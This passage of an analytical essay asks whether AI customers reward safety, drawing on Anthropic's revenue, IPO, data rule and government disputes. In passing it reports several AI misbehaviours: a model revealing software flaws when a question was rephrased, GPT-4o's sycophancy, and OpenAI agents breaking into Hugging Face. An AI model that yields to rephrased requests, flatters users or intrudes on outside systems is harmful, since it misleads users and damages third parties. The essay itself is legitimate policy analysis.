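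Anthropic's lead was also widest in coding. By Whalesbook's figures, it had 54% of that market in late 2025 and OpenAI had 21%. That gap of 33 percentage points compares with 13 across all business spending on access to models. Analysts at PitchBook (2026) based their case for Anthropic's lasting advantage on its lead in coding tests. Some of Anthropic's lead in coding may come from alignment work that makes Claude more honest with programmers, but none of it comes from filters that block questions about nerve gas.

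Few surveys ask buyers for their reasons. In the most relevant one, Menlo asked 600 American technology buyers in 2024 why their companies changed models. Security and safety was the most common reason (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%), but these figures are too close to rank with confidence. Because security and safety were combined in one answer, a company afraid of leaking its own data would give the same answer as one afraid of helping terrorists, although the first worry is probably far more common.

 

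By mid-2025, Menlo was reporting that performance drove most switching.

Buyers also care about price. In June 2026 Axios described a company that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. It also quoted an executive who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". The heaviest AI spenders among Ramp's clients cut back after July, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026).

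From September, Anthropic cut its list prices by 20% and the price of rereading stored text by 60%. By October, customers were using its models 1.5 to 1.8 times as much per day as in the third quarter, CFi.CN reports. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models, Claude's share rose from 13.3% to 34.8%. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.1 in September, with better performance and looser safeguards, so lower prices may explain only part of the increase. Customers were responding to some mix of price, quality and fewer refusals, none of which is an extra safety measure.

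Customers could still treat safety as an entry requirement. A bank might reject every supplier it distrusts and then choose the best coding model among the rest. In that case safety wouldn't explain why Anthropic beat OpenAI, but the bank would drop either company that became careless.

### Sales lost to strict rules

Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, the first full quarter under its 30-day data retention rule. OpenAI and other rivals kept offering zero data retention. Aaron Levie, who runs the file-storage company Box, had predicted that Anthropic would "see it in the revenue" and change course, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

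Mowshowitz includes the data rule among the likely causes of the slowdown and notes that Anthropic discusses the problem in its prospectus. He also mentions that users disliked several Opus models, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive and that demand may dip in summer. CFi.CN blames the price cuts instead, but Anthropic's figures don't support this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that new prices and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, still far below 144%.

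The data rule may have cost Anthropic less revenue than customers' complaints suggest. The rule applied only to Mythos-class models, so a bank that rejected Fable 5 could keep using an older Claude model under its existing contract. If it did, Anthropic lost only the extra amount the bank would have spent on Fable 5. Anthropic hasn't published a total for the lost revenue.

Enforcing the rules against misuse could cost more than running classifiers. Anthropic told investors that customers it had flagged for breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of revenue, and that stricter enforcement might slow its growth. At the third quarter's rate, that share was $850 million to $1.2 billion every three months. Some breaches, such as reselling access without permission, may have little to do with safety. But 5–7% is at least 25 times the 0.2% of revenue that the 2026 classifiers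 cost in the earlier example, and a company that checked its customers less carefully could keep that revenue.

### What investors bought

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an IPO. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the shares rose 17% on the first day. Two Fortune articles reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December.

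In its prospectus, Anthropic presented safety as both a purpose and a risk. On the cover, it described its legal form as "consistent with our commitment" to safety. But it also warned that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to look like a normal business with a grand mission. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its AI research.

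Ordinary shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to drop a safety measure. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have a large personal interest in the share price, since Anthropic's stock-based pay came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, an average of about $415,000 for each of its roughly 5,300 staff.

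Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether a company could keep its safety promises under pressure by asking who can stop a launch, what a 90-day delay would cost and what happens to managers who ignore the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether a model is safe enough to proceed. The board and the trust must also approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create most of the risk.

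Anthropic could afford the delay. Losing an entire quarter's revenue would have used up only 13% of its $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, and a delayed launch would cost much less because customers would keep paying for existing models. But Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. That is almost 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company can pay its suppliers only if it keeps growing quickly.

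On 30 November, Amodei announced the six-week postponement of the next model's training, and four days later the shares were well above the offer price. This suggests that investors didn't see the delay as a serious threat, but it doesn't show that they welcomed it. They may have been reacting to reports of slow growth at OpenAI, and a delay that postpones new capabilities by only a few days gives them little to fear.

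### Safety as a brand

Critics and admirers of Anthropic agree that its reputation for safety helps it commercially. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety signed the day before the flotation, accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed it within a week.

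The signatories want very different things. They include Nate Soares, who leads a research institute that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who has campaigned to speed AI up. One signatory co-founded xAI, a competitor. This range of views makes it harder to dismiss the criticism as coming from one faction, but the statement contains no evidence about why customers buy Claude. The record flotation went ahead the next day, so the criticism evidently didn't put off enough investors to stop it.

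Safety was also the main topic when Dreamforce, the annual conference of the business software company Salesforce, opened in September. According to *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (Kelly, 2026), Amodei and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, appeared together to discuss a joint product called Claudeforce but spent most of the time on the pace of AI development. Amodei called for companies to "invest more in safety" and then agree on standards for everyone.

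A seller wouldn't raise the subject in front of thousands of buyers if it expected to lose sales by doing so. But AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently been involved in security incidents, so the audience would probably have asked about it anyway. OpenAI's Altman and xAI's Musk had also endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, and customers can't use that message to choose between suppliers if every supplier repeats it.

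### What consumers demanded

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. In OpenAI's tests, the new model gave sycophantic answers to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. Many users complained that it felt cold and that they had lost a companion. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer.

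OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that could still have been several hundred thousand people. The figure also understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because by then users had to pay for it and select it themselves. Most people who liked it probably wanted a friendlier model and didn't think of flattery as a danger. Still, some of OpenAI's keenest customers wanted the old version back after the company made its product safer in one respect.

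xAI's customers didn't leave during the scandal over Grok's sexualised images either. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million such images in 11 days around the start of 2026. Reuters later reported, using data from the research firm Apptopia, that Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. Heavy promotion on X may explain the rise, and some new users may have come because of the images. Either way, the scandal didn't cost xAI enough users to show in the total.

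### After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 should have been a good test of whether businesses punish unsafe suppliers, because it was public and embarrassing and the victim was another company. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when it should have picked up if customers had moved there because of the break-in. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had struggled in those months relative to OpenAI.

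OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of September, while the market had expected nearly $70 billion, according to *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售，市场重新审视增长与资本开支* (吕, 2026). But the article doesn't connect the shortfall to the break-in, and expectations may have been too high. Some regulated firms may also have wanted to leave OpenAI that summer but stayed because Anthropic's data rule made it harder to move to Fable. Any lost contracts are hard to trace to the break-in, because companies seldom announce why they changed supplier.

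California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the state wins, OpenAI will have to pay for harm to an outsider, even though its customers seem to have overlooked that harm.

Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to its users, and eight other states followed in October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight states claim that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different ages. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

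These cases are too recent to have produced large penalties. A penalty of $1.5 billion, the size of Anthropic's copyright settlement, would equal 3% of OpenAI's annual revenue. That would justify a costly safeguard only if OpenAI expected to face such a penalty again.

### Two government penalties for Anthropic

The American government punished Anthropic twice in 2026, first for restricting its models too much and then for allegedly restricting them too little.

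The first dispute began when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused, seeking to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation barred military contractors from using Claude, according to *AI, at a Crossroads* (edgyoptimist). *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models.

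The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

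The designation hasn't visibly hurt Anthropic's total sales, which more than doubled in the following quarter. Its contract with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, less than 2% of that quarter's revenue. Some consumers rewarded the refusal. After OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. TechCrunch reported estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before, and that downloads of Claude rose by 51%.

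This is the best evidence that consumers will switch to a company because of its principles. But they were reacting to a widely publicised political fight, and most safeguards never make the news. Consumers also bring in much less of Anthropic's revenue than businesses, which accounted for 80% of it by PitchBook's estimate.

The second penalty came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline. According to media reports that Roytburg cites, Amazon researchers had found they could get Fable to reveal software flaws by rephrasing a question, and Amazon had taken the finding to the White House. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors but also sells competing models, so analysts disagreed about its motives.

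Experts also disagreed about the danger. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, argued that withdrawing the models would hurt defenders as well as attackers, and that the government should have reported the problem to the company and let the company fix it.

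Anthropic's revenue averaged $127 million a day that quarter. If the two models would have brought in a tenth of that, the 19 days offline cost the company about $240 million. Fable returned with the extra classifier that blocked the technique, so the order did produce a safeguard. A penalty of that size could persuade other companies to test their safeguards more carefully before launch, but only if they know what the government will punish. Wysopal complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials had decided.

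The Pentagon dispute, by contrast, added a penalty to the decision rule for keeping a restriction. The Pentagon was like the car owners who wanted lenient emissions tests, except that it could also punish a supplier that refused. To avoid both kinds of trouble, a developer would strengthen its safeguards against hackers and drop its objections to military use.

### How to separate safety from capability

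Sales totals can't show why customers chose Claude, because Anthropic often changes its models, prices and safeguards together. Researchers could learn more by asking business buyers to choose between unnamed models, as Emami-Naeini and colleagues did with consumers and smart devices. The researchers would randomly vary each model's price, coding score, rate of invented facts and resistance to misuse. If buyers paid 10% more for fewer invented facts but nothing extra for better resistance to misuse, that would support the idea that customers pay only for their own safety.

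Spending records like Ramp's could show how customers respond to a real incident. Suppose banks cut their spending on OpenAI by 10% in the three months after the Hugging Face break-in, while design studios cut theirs by 2%. Both groups could buy the same models at the same prices, so the difference would suggest that banks, the more cautious customers, had reacted to the incident. Researchers would have to account for the data rule, which affected banks more than studios during the same months.

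AI companies could also run their own experiments. Anthropic could offer the same model at the same price to two randomly chosen groups of low-risk business customers, one with 30-day data retention and one without. If customers in the first group spent an average of $92,000 and those in the second spent $100,000, the retention rule would be costing Anthropic 8% of its sales to such customers. A similar trial could show some customers detailed safety test results and others only the usual sales material, to see whether the first group bought more.
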